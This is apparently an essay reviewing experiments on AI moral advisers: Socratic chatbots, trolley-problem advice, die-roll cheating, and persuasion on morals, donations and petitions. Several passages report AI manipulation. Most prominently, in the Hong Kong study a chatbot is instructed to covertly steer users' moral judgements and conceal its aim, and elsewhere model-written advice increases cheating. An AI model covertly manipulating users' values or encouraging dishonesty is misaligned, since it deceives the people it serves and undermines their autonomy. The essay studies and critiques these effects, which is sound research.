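*Bridging ancient wisdom and cognitive engagement* (2026) reports a trial of Gitaverse, a chatbot that teaches moral ideas from classical philosophical texts. Its users averaged 6.60 on a quiz about moral concepts, against 6.55 for people who read the material and 5.10 for a passive control group, so the chatbot taught about as well as reading did. But the quiz measured comprehension, and someone can explain a text's teaching on duty without accepting it.

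In *Blackboard's AI Conversations and the Potential of Socratic AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot built into a university's learning software discussed social justice with 79 students of primary education, mainly by asking them questions. Sustained questioning moved the students from superficial answers towards more reflective ones that took account of context. This is encouraging, but it describes their answers during the conversation, and they may not have reasoned any differently afterwards.

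Ethics teaching without a chatbot has been tested more rigorously. *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students* (2026) describes a four-week course module that included discussion of dilemmas. The researchers randomly assigned whole groups of students to the module or to their usual coursework. Afterwards, the module groups scored 0.75 standard deviations higher on ethical judgement about AI, and they kept part of that gain four weeks later. The researchers also measured what students intended to do. Trials of questioning chatbots could copy this design and also measure conduct, which none of these four studies did.

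None of them compared a machine that questions people about a moral problem with one that gives a verdict on it. That comparison would test the central claim for Socratic assistants, particularly if participants then faced new problems alone. If Hills is right about understanding, people who answered questions should handle the new problems better than people who received verdicts, even if both groups reached the same decision on the original problem.

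### Whether questions steer

The woman in the hospital might reach a different decision if the assistant asked other questions. "What would your father want to know?" draws attention to her father's interests, and "How would your brother feel if you told?" draws attention to her brother's. Both questions are fair, but an assistant that asked only one would be taking a side. She might also be less likely to notice this than if the assistant gave her a verdict, because the conclusion would seem to be her own.

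In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to covertly steer people's moral judgements and to end each round with a key question.

An adviser can also steer people without anyone intending it. Richter cites evidence that recent versions of ChatGPT tend to give utilitarian answers, and warns that such assumptions can guide users who are unaware of them. A model with that leaning might ask about consequences more often than about promises. The Socratic assistant's standards may not be neutral either. Giubilini and colleagues argue that its demand for logical rigour can favour the theory that moral judgements are beliefs, which are true or false, and leave too little room for emotion.

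No adviser can ask every question, so some influence is unavoidable, as it is with a teacher or a friend. The influence is acceptable if it would persist after the user learned why each question was asked. If the assistant explained that it had asked about the will because her father could still change it, she would have just as much reason to consider the question. But a question chosen to wear down her loyalty to her brother would influence her much less once she knew its purpose. Designers could show users the reason for each question and require the assistant to look for the best case on each side. Researchers could check for steering by giving similar people the same dilemma with different sets of questions and comparing their decisions.

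### Whether better reasoning leads to action

Someone may reason well and still not act on the conclusion, like the diner who sees that her order is inconsistent and eats the steak anyway. Landes and colleagues expect inspiration machines to improve motives indirectly, by making people more sensitive to the moral features of a situation and more critical of their own positions. That may happen, but they offer a philosophical argument and no test, and the study of ethics professors gives little reason to assume it.

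In *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, Klincewicz (2016) describes a harder case. John, a white American raised among racists, sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does not report it. An adviser that applies John's own values tells him that justice and benevolence, both of which he rates as highly as possible, require him to report the officer. Klincewicz thinks John would still do nothing, and would say that he cares a great deal about justice but that Chinese people do not count in this situation.

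Klincewicz was criticising an earlier adviser that ranks options by the user's values, and a Socratic assistant could do a little more. It could ask John what about being Chinese makes the abuse acceptable, and whether he would accept that reason if the officer had abused him. These questions challenge the exception John has made, which the earlier adviser does not question. Volkman and Gabriels also think Klincewicz overstates his point, because greater consistency and better information can help people whose values are already roughly sound. John would be harder to help this way, because he has had years of practice at explaining his prejudice away and could do the same when the assistant questions him.

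Klincewicz's machine would instead tell John directly that he should report the officer, and would give reasons from Kantian ethics, which is based on duty and respect for persons, or from utilitarianism. Klincewicz expects it to persuade some people who would not be persuaded by the same arguments from a human, partly because people place a "sometimes undue trust" in automated technology. If John acts because of that trust, he will be deferring to the machine, however good its arguments are, though the person the officer abused would still be better off for the report.

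## Whether people follow a machine's moral advice

Klincewicz's plan for John works only if people do what a machine tells them is right. Researchers have tested this with verdict advice, which tells people what to do and sometimes why. Most experiments measure judgement, usually about imaginary deaths, and a few measure conduct, usually whether people report a die roll honestly. People readily followed advice about the imaginary deaths. When they could earn money by lying, they followed advice to cheat but not advice to be honest.

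### Opposite advice about the same dilemma

Soon after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*The moral authority of ChatGPT*, 2023). Its first answer favoured the sacrifice. When they reworded the question and asked again, its answers supported or opposed the sacrifice at random.

Researchers showed one of ChatGPT's answers to people who had to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it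 came from a "moral advisor".

The advice changed judgements significantly in both versions. A follow-up paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), gives the percentages for the bridge. When ChatGPT advised pushing the stranger, 63% of people thought it right to do so, compared with 25% when it advised against it. With the "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%. Krügel and colleagues conclude that knowing the adviser is a chatbot does not protect people. It may protect them a little, since the gap was 38 points for ChatGPT and 55 for the "moral advisor", though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

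The experiment had no group without advice, so it shows only how people given one recommendation differed from people given the opposite one. The researchers also analysed only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could afterwards identify both their adviser and its recommendation. The others had probably paid less attention, and the advice may have affected them less.

Participants also seemed to underestimate the influence of the advice. When the researchers asked whether they would have made the same judgement without it, 80% said yes, though only 67% thought the same of the other participants. The 80% figure is weak evidence of underestimation by itself, because it could be accurate. If 44% of people would have approved of pushing the stranger without advice, for example, ChatGPT needed to change the minds of only 19% of each group to produce approval rates of 63% and 25%.

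The better evidence comes from the judgements that participants thought they would have made without the advice. These still differed in the direction of the advice they had read, whereas they would have been about the same if participants had discounted it correctly. Some people had therefore adopted a chatbot's random answer and believed it had been their view all along.

### Whether reasons make a difference

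People may have followed ChatGPT's advice because it came with arguments. To test this, Krügel and colleagues ran a second experiment in May 2023 with 1,269 participants who passed the same checks. They used only the bridge dilemma and two of the earlier answers. For some participants, they deleted every sentence of argument and left only the recommendation.

| Adviser and form of advice | Approved of pushing when advised to push | Approved of pushing when advised not to |
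|---|---|---|
| "Moral advisor", with argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |

In every comparison, adding an argument made no significant difference to whether participants followed the advice. They did rate ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95 out of 6) than without one (3.29).

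Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma unpleasant, take any advice as a way out and then tell themselves the advice was good. In the published version of their paper, *Justification optional*, they say more cautiously that advice "might" offer an easy escape. Their evidence is that people who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible than people who followed identical advice from a "moral advisor" did. They also rated ChatGPT lower on moral authority. The researchers think these people exaggerated the quality of the advice to make up for ChatGPT's lower moral authority. But the comparison covers only people who followed the advice. If people need more convincing to follow a chatbot, those who followed it would have found the advice more plausible from the start.

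Participants may also have learned nothing new from the arguments. Anyone who has read the bridge dilemma already knows that five lives are at stake and that saving them means killing a bystander. An argument might make more difference if it included something the person had overlooked, such as a legal duty or an effect on someone else.

Reasons did matter in a more recent experiment by Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, adapting a classic conformity method in which everyone else in a group gives the same wrong answer. In 12 of the dilemmas, one group heard answers that went against common moral norms from people on a video call who were secretly working for the researchers. A second group heard the same answers from a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. For a third group, the voice also gave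 a sentence or two of justification, for example that one option would save more lives. A control group heard no answers.

The researchers scored conformity on a scale where lower numbers mean more conformity. The average score was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. Conformity was lower with the answers-only AI than with either of the others by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. The difference between the human majority and the AI that gave reasons was not statistically significant. In interviews, people who had heard only answers tended to dismiss the machine as soulless or not yet fully trained.

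Participants answered both aloud and in writing. The spoken answer differed from the written one in 56% of cases in the group with the human majority, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't. People who went along with a human majority were often just avoiding disapproval, as one participant implied by asking "what is AI going to do to me?" Those who agreed with the AI seem to have meant it. Venerina and colleagues suspect that such changes would last, but did not question anyone again later.

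This study is weaker evidence than the Krügel experiments. The groups were small, and because no human majority gave reasons, the study can't show whether reasons matter more when they come from a machine. The paper is also unclear about its main measure. It describes the score as the distance between a participant's answers and those predicted from the control group, so a low score should mean the participant resisted the influence, yet it treats a low score as conformity.

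If both results are right, repetition may explain the difference. People may take one surprising answer as a sign that the machine has information they lack, but think it is broken if it gives a dozen without explanation. Neither team tested this.

### A consistent adviser

Early ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on the trolley problem, but Krügel and colleagues report in their follow-up that later versions reliably recognised the dilemma and no longer advised for or against the sacrifice. This improvement is narrow, because few people who need moral advice ask about trolley problems. The woman with the dying father, for example, writes about debts and her brother. Krügel and colleagues point out that a chatbot may not recognise the moral problem in an everyday request, and that a chatbot would be fairly useless if it declined to help whenever a moral question came up.

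A researcher can measure a model's consistency by posing the same problem in many wordings, changing details that should make no difference, such as names, and counting how often the recommendation changes. A user can run a rough version of this test by asking twice, and opposite answers would give her reason not to rely on either.

Consistent advice can still be wrong, and the consistency can make the error harder to notice. A model that always favours the greater total benefit, the leaning Richter warned about, pushes all its users the same way, whereas random answers would push them in different directions. Asking the model again won't reveal the problem, because it will give the same answer.

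### Advice about a die roll

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, measured conduct rather than judgement. Their 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. The researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of them according to their reports, from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six. They could not tell whether any individual had lied, but honest reports should average 3.5, so a higher group average shows that some people lied.

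Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged them either to be honest or to cheat. Other people had written some of the texts, and a language model had produced the rest. The researchers told some participants which source theirs came from, and told others only that there was an equal chance of either. A further group read no advice. These are the results for participants who did not know the source:

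| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| To be honest, from AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| To be honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| To cheat, from AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| To cheat, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |
| Expected if everyone is honest | 3.50 | 16.7% |

The AI's advice to cheat raised the average report by 0.61, or about 15%. This more than doubled the report's excess over an honest average, from 0.48 to 1.09. Advice to be honest made no significant difference, whether a person or the AI wrote it.

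Disclosing the source did not reduce cheating. Participants who knew that an AI had written the advice to cheat reported an average of 4.61, almost the same as those who did not know. When people had to guess the source, 49.9% were right, about the rate expected by chance.

The model was GPT-J, an open-source system from 2021 far less capable than current chatbots. Leib and colleagues trained it further on the texts people had written, then had human coders remove any that were incoherent or unclear. The model produced fixed texts and could not respond to the reader. The experiment therefore shows that even a weak model can encourage cheating, but it is poor evidence that a current model could not encourage honesty, especially if it could answer objections in conversation.

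### Robots that ask people to be honest

In *Robots as Moral Advisors*, Boyoung Kim, Wen and colleagues tested whether a robot's moral advice could discourage cheating. They had 199 people recruited online watch videos of a small humanoid robot called NAO before reporting a die roll. Reporting a five paid the most, $0.90, and reporting a six paid nothing. The robot told some participants that cheating was morally wrong, a rule in the deontological style. It told others that cheating would make them a cheater, an appeal to character, as in virtue ethics. It told a third group that a good member of their community of online workers would not cheat at the others' expense. This message draws on Confucian role ethics, which emphasises what people owe others in their particular roles.

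If everyone were honest, about 17% of participants would report rolling a five. In the control group, 35% reported one, compared with 38% of those who heard the rule, 48% of those who heard the appeal to character and 43% of those who heard the appeal to their role. None of the groups that received advice differed significantly from the control group. The control group also faced moral pressure, because the robot had told everyone that cheating would leave less money for the next participant. The experiment therefore shows only that one more sentence of advice did not help, and with about 50 people in each group, it could have missed a modest effect.

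Later work makes it less likely that earlier research missed an effect. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) report three studies with 1,693 participants, in which a robot's moral advice again failed to reduce cheating, even when the researchers introduced the robot as having moral capacity. Participants who saw the robot as more morally capable were more likely to cheat. The researchers attribute this to reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be restricting one's freedom. However, they did not set out to test this explanation, and the link between perceived moral capability and cheating is a correlation.

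Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) compared a robot with a human adviser and found that an appeal to people's roles could reduce cheating when it came from the human, but none of the robot's advice did. A reminder about the community may be more persuasive from someone who could belong to it.

In *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, Wen, Kim and colleagues (2021) report signs that a robot's appeals to roles work better when people also do reflection exercises. That would fit the case for advisers that ask questions, but it would be hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the robot rather than the exercises.

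### Why advice to cheat works better

The simplest explanation is that people want the money, and advice to cheat gives them an excuse to take it, whereas advice to be honest gives them nothing they want. Someone tempted to report a two as a five can tell herself that others would do the same.

After the task, Leib and colleagues asked participants how acceptable, common and justifiable it was to report a higher number than the real one. People who had read advice to cheat gave higher ratings on all three than people who had read advice to be honest. For example, they rated it 41 for justifiability on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 28. When the researchers adjusted for these ratings and for how much responsibility people assigned to the adviser, the estimated effect of advice to cheat fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.40.

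Whom participants held responsible did not predict what they reported. They mostly held themselves responsible, whether a person or an AI had advised them. If the advice was an excuse, it seems to have worked by making cheating look normal rather than by letting people blame the adviser. But participants gave these ratings after reporting their roll, so those who cheated may have called it justifiable because they had just done it. Leib and colleagues acknowledge this and draw no conclusion about causes.

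Another possibility is that most people were already honest, so advice to be honest could change little. In the delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues, 95% of people who reported for themselves were honest, according to PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*. Leib and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their figures allow a rough check. The average report without advice was 3.98. Advice to be honest could lower it by at most 0.48, to 3.5, while advice to cheat could raise it by up to 2.02, to 6. The AI's advice to cheat raised it by 0.61, or 30% of the possible increase.

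If advice to be honest had been equally powerful, it would have removed 30% of 0.48, or about 0.14. The experiment could not have detected a change that small. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the AI's advice to be honest runs from a fall of 0.275 to a rise of 0.314. The result is therefore consistent with this advice having no effect, and also with it being as effective as advice to be dishonest, in proportion to the change that was possible.

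Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that having little cheating to reduce is not the whole reason machines' honest advice fails. In the control group of *Robots as Moral Advisors*, twice as many people claimed the top payment as expected, so there was plenty of cheating, but the robot did not reduce it. The human adviser did, which suggests that people can be talked out of cheating in this kind of task. Perhaps honest advice works only when people care what the adviser thinks of them, while advice to cheat works from any source because people already have a motive to accept it.

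### Machines as role models

Susan Leigh Anderson hoped that machines would improve people by example, but most of this research tests advice. Robots that fail as advisers could still succeed as examples, just as a colleague who returns an overpayment may influence people who would resent a lecture from her about honesty.

People may follow a role model because they admire her, and to admire a machine they would have to see it as having some moral standing. Participants in Krügel and colleagues' follow-up gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the "moral advisor", and in Kim and colleagues' studies, people who thought more highly of the robot's moral capacity cheated more. Neither finding is encouraging for machines as role models, though admiring a robot for what it does may be different from thinking it capable of moral judgement.

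An example can also show people what is normal. If a traveller sees everyone on a tram buying a ticket when no inspector is around, she learns something about how people behave there. She learns much less from seeing a robot buy one, because its owner programmed it to. Leib and colleagues considered whether people might treat an AI's advice as a summary of what many humans think, since it was trained on human writing, but they found its advice no more influential than one person's.

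A machine's example seems most useful where people lack skill rather than motivation. A new shop assistant may want to admit that she overcharged a customer but not know how to say it. If she sees a chatbot admit such a mistake and apologise without making excuses, she can copy the wording without having to admire the chatbot.

Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues in which the presence of a robotic head made people more honest. This is evidence that a machine can influence conduct without giving advice, but people may have been more honest only because they felt watched. To test whether people follow a robot's example, researchers could have participants watch a robot roll a die and truthfully report a low number at a cost to its owner, then roll for themselves in private. Other participants could watch the robot lie, or watch a person do either. If people copied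 the lying robot but not the honest one, the examples machines set would be more likely to harm people's honesty than to improve it.

### When following advice is an improvement

People in the trolley experiments followed advice whether it was for or against pushing the stranger. The adviser therefore influenced them, but the value of that influence depends on how often the adviser is right compared with the people it advises.

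As an invented example, suppose that 60 out of 100 people would judge a case correctly on their own, and that 40 of the 100, who are as accurate as the rest, will adopt whatever the adviser recommends. The other 60 will make 36 correct judgements. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, its followers will average 32 correct judgements, and the total will rise from 60 to 68. If it picks at random between two answers, they will average 20, and the total will fall to 56.

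In Krügel and colleagues' follow-up, people accepted bare recommendations just as often as reasoned ones, which suggests that they weren't using the arguments to check whether the advice was good. A more informative test would give people either a sound argument or an obviously flawed one for the same recommendation. If people followed both equally often, giving reasons would do little to protect them from a bad adviser.

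Leib and colleagues' results are easier to evaluate, because they concern honesty, an uncontested norm. Advice to cheat made people less honest, while advice to be honest had no detectable effect. An AI adviser that recommended honesty to half its users and cheating to the other half would leave the average report at about 4.3, compared with 3.98 for people with no adviser. A developer could prevent that harm by making sure the adviser never recommended cheating, but this evidence suggests that its users would then be about as honest as people without one.

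## Conversations that change moral views and charitable giving

Most of the advice in the trolley and die-roll experiments was a short text that could not respond to its reader. In a conversation, a chatbot can ask someone why she disagrees and answer her objection, so it might do more to change her mind. In several experiments published in 2026, people talked to a chatbot before judging a moral problem or deciding what to give to charity. The conversations affected both their judgments and their donations, but the chatbots argued for whatever the researchers told them to, so these effects alone don't show whether anyone's morals improved.

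### Separating two moral inclinations

Suppose townspeople are hiding from soldiers who intend to kill them, and a baby among them is about to cry. Smothering the baby would save everyone else. Someone who thinks this is appropriate may care deeply about saving lives, or may just have few qualms about killing, and her answer doesn't show which. Psychologists separate these possibilities with process dissociation, a method that, according to *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, comes from memory research.

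The method uses two versions of each dilemma. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes the other version of this one, in which the soldiers would only force the townspeople to do hard labour. Killing the baby would then do more harm than good, so utilitarians and deontologists should both reject it. They should disagree when the soldiers intend to kill everyone.

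The method assumes that consequences decide a person's answer in a share U of cases. In the remaining cases, she rejects the harm whatever it would achieve in a share D, and otherwise accepts it. She therefore rejects harm that does not produce the best outcome at a rate of U + (1 − U) × D, and harm that does produce it at a rate of (1 − U) × D. Researchers observe these two rates and work backwards:

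U = rejection rate when harm does not produce the best outcome − rejection rate when it does

D = rejection rate when harm produces the best outcome ÷ (1 − U)

If someone's rejection rates are 90% and 50%, U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D is 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83. If another person's are 60% and 50%, U is 0.1 and D is 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56. Both accept half of the harms that produce the best outcome, so they would get the same score on a test with only the usual kind of dilemma. But the first person is more responsive to consequences and more averse to causing harm.

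The measure depends on how researchers sort the dilemmas, and *Social class and moral judgment* notes that this sorting rests on assumptions about which answers fit each theory. A participant may also refuse to smother the baby because she doubts that the soldiers would hear it. The formula would count her refusal as a sign of a deontological inclination, although she was thinking about consequences.

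### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used process dissociation to test two chatbots built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. They gave one chatbot deontological principles and the other utilitarian ones. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks later, they judged all 20 alone again. The discussions averaged two or three exchanges per dilemma.

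The scores appear to be standardised, so 0 is about the average for the whole experiment and 1 is about one standard deviation above it.

| Chatbot | Participants' inclination | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
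| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and did not significantly change the other. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments. Participants gave their final answers without a chatbot, so they were probably not just being agreeable. But the dilemmas were the same each time, so some participants may have remembered their earlier answers. New dilemmas would have shown whether people had adopted a principle they could apply elsewhere.

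The researchers also report that the deontological shift partly faded while the utilitarian shift remained stable, but their figures barely support this contrast. The deontological score fell by 0.23 and the utilitarian score by 0.16. Only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the researchers did not test whether the two falls differed.

### From dilemmas to policies

In a further experiment, 274 Americans talked to one of the chatbots or judged the dilemmas without one. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who talked to the deontological one scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination and 0.75 lower on utilitarian inclination. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67 standard deviations and left deontological inclination about the same.

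Participants then rated 11 policies that their local government was supposedly considering, such as compulsory vaccination, compulsory organ donation and the torture of terrorists. The chatbots had not discussed any of them. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological chatbot, by strengthening participants' deontological inclination, made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies and reduced their agreement with 10. The significant reductions were between about 0.2 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy.

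These are indirect effects, which combine the chatbot's influence on moral inclination with the relationship between inclination and policy views. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random but could not assign moral inclinations, so the estimates assume that inclinations cause policy views. Instead, a general reluctance to approve of drastic measures could both raise someone's deontological score and lower their support for every listed policy. The researchers similarly think that deontological reasoning makes people wary of endorsing changes that might violate a moral value, so people prefer to leave existing policies alone.

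Few people would welcome all of these changes. The estimates imply, for example, that the same chatbot reduced support for both torture and compulsory vaccination.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng and colleagues report an experiment in which participants' first answers determined which way a chatbot pushed them. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes his relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, participants talked to the chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

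For four of the acts, the chatbot covertly tried to change the participant's judgement as they discussed it. If she had rated the act above 5, the chatbot tried to make her more lenient, for example by asking about the manager's motives or the pressure he was under. If she had rated it below 5, the chatbot tried to make her stricter, perhaps by drawing attention to people he had harmed. For ratings of exactly 5, the direction was random. For the other four acts, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

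Forty-seven people rated the acts again about two weeks later. Only 26 of them had given any act a low enough rating for the chatbot to push them towards a stricter view.

| Conversation | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

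Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and these ratings changed less. The chatbot had a small overall effect on them straight after the conversation, but the effect was no longer detectable two weeks later. The only sign of a lasting change was among people pushed towards stricter judgement, whose average punishment rating rose from 3.23 to 4.25 by the follow-up. Punishment ratings may have changed less because the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality. A person can also disapprove of the manager more strongly without wanting him punished more severely.

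Teng and colleagues report very large effects for the stricter direction, of 1.58 standard deviations straight after the conversation and 2.27 two weeks later. (The abstract gives 2.07 as the largest effect.) They say the effect grew over time, but the average rating rose by only 0.23 points between the conversation and the follow-up, which was not statistically significant. A common way to calculate such an effect is to divide each change by the pooled standard deviation of the ratings before and after. This gives about 0.95 both times, which is still a large effect but comes from 26 people and shows no sign of growth.

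Regression to the mean is a more serious problem. Someone in a bad mood who rates the manager's act 8 will probably rate it lower next time, whether or not she talks to a chatbot. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. Because this chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, its influence would be hard to distinguish from this natural drift. The main comparison with the neutral conversations doesn't solve the problem, because the researchers counted movement towards the chatbot's hidden aim as persuasion but let rises and falls cancel out in the neutral conversations.

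For a fairer comparison, the researchers also matched acts that participants had rated above 5 before the chatbot discussed them with acts rated above 5 before neutral conversations, and did the same for low ratings. Straight after the conversations, ratings had changed only for the acts that the chatbot had discussed, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. But over the next two weeks, the high ratings from the neutral conversations also fell, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, so the gap narrowed. The researchers did not test whether the total change by the follow-up was larger for the discussed acts than for the matched ones.

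Lyu and colleagues provide better evidence that a chatbot can change moral judgements for two weeks, because they assigned the chatbots at random and did not base the direction of persuasion on people's first answers.

### Influence in either direction

The two chatbots in that experiment used the same language model and were almost equally effective. The deontological one raised the inclination it promoted by 0.83 and the utilitarian one by 0.84. People who talked to the deontological chatbot became less willing to accept a harm that would produce the best outcome, while those who talked to the utilitarian one became more willing. The two groups had started from about the same point, so they cannot both have moved closer to the right answer.

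In the Hong Kong experiment, the chatbot's instructions did not depend on the right rating for each act, so it would have tried to make one participant more lenient about the manager and another stricter. Because people started from different points, both kinds of change could still have been improvements if the right rating happened to be near the middle.

A large shift is therefore evidence that a chatbot influenced people, but not that it improved their views. The nearly equal effects give no sign that a chatbot defending the better view has an advantage, and people were similarly willing to follow one-off verdict advice in either direction. However, the experiment was not designed to test for such an advantage, because philosophers still dispute which of these two theories is better. Researchers could test for one by having chatbots argue for and against something that hardly anyone disputes,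 such as returning a lost wallet, and seeing whether the case for returning it persuades more people. Until there is evidence of such an advantage, the effect on users depends mostly on the chatbot's instructions, and so on who chooses the values that a widely used machine promotes.

### Donation appeals by machines and by people

People disagree less about whether it is good to give to charity than about whether it is right to kill one person to save five, so an increase in donations looks more like an improvement. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) compared donation appeals written by a language model with appeals written by people. They ran two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer research charity, and could divide a $0.10 bonus between themselves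 and the charities.

The language model GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts. Some posts matched the reader's age, sex, politics and religion, some were generic, and others were mismatched. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might read an appeal meant for a young, left-wing, non-religious woman.

In one experiment, the human writers had training in behavioural science. On average, each of their posts received 12.7% of a participant's bonus, compared with 14.2% for each of the model's. In the other experiment, ordinary Americans competed for $10 prizes and wrote their personalised posts for people like themselves. Their posts received 10.5%, compared with 13.3% for the model's. Both differences were statistically significant, but each was less than a third of a cent per post.

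Personalisation helped only in the experiment with ordinary writers, where posts matched to the reader received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. In the other experiment, matched posts did no better than generic ones, but mismatched posts attracted less money. Readers in both experiments found the model's mismatched posts less persuasive than its generic ones.

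Participants saw all six posts on one page, and nobody decided without seeing appeals. The experiments therefore show which posts attracted a larger share of the money, not whether the model made anyone more generous. The researchers also rotated the charities among the kinds of post, so the model's advantage did not depend on which charity did better work, and moving part of a cent from one cancer charity to another because the second one's post is better written is not a moral improvement.

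### A chatbot against professional fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured whether people gave more in total. Some participants had a text conversation with the language model Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

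The researchers instructed the chatbot to explain what individual donations achieve. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered the best of them prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the neutral conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the chatbot raised it by 21.3 pence. However, the canvassers typed to strangers, and the researchers acknowledge that people may be more or less persuasive in person.

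In both this experiment and the one by Caffier and colleagues, participants gave up money they could have kept, whereas the Americans who rated policies only said how they would vote. But the money came from a small bonus that the researchers had offered, and people may give that away more easily than their wages. Donating 50 pence of a bonus also doesn't show that someone would set up a monthly payment.

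About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. The conversation had raised the earlier donation, but neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this one.

The same paper includes experiments on political views, in which the chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 over a typical period of ten months. Changes in moral views may fade at a different rate, but this decline is a reason not to assume that a change lasting two weeks will last a year.

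### Helping people act on what they already think

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the conversations that change people's views also change what they do. In experiments with 14,779 people in Britain, chatbots tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address and submitted the form. In the larger of two experiments, these conversations increased signing by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation.

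The conversations that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. The two effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05) across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and a later test of eight persuasive strategies also found no significant correlation. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get them to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping them plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points.

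The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who already had.

This is some of the best evidence that conversation with a machine can improve people's conduct by their own standards. Suppose a woman has long thought that farmers should treat pigs better but has never acted on that view. A chatbot that helps her do so brings her conduct closer to her judgement, which the diner with the steak failed to do by herself. But the same technique would presumably work just as well for someone with a cruel cause.

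### When persuasion becomes manipulation

A fundraiser who truthfully tells a man what £20 would buy for a clinic gives him a reason to donate that he can assess for himself. If she invents the figure, his £20 helps the clinic just as much, but she has manipulated him. Persuasion gives people relevant reasons and leaves them able to weigh those reasons, whereas manipulation relies on people not weighing them properly, for example because they believe something false or don't know what the other person is trying to do.

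The two are not always easy to tell apart. A photograph of a hungry child may help a donor take seriously a fact she already knew. It may also lead her to give to a badly run charity without looking into it. The emotion is the same in both cases, so the difference is whether it helps her see the situation accurately.

A chatbot can also manipulate people without lying. The one in the Hong Kong experiment could have misled people about the manager with only true statements, by mentioning some facts and leaving out others. If a participant learned that it would have argued the opposite if her first rating had been lower, she would have good reason to distrust its emphasis. Participants found it no less likeable or convincing than the neutral chatbot, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they were unaware of its aim. That is weak evidence, since people can like someone they know is trying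 to change their mind. But the chatbot was clearly instructed to conceal which way it was trying to move participants' views.

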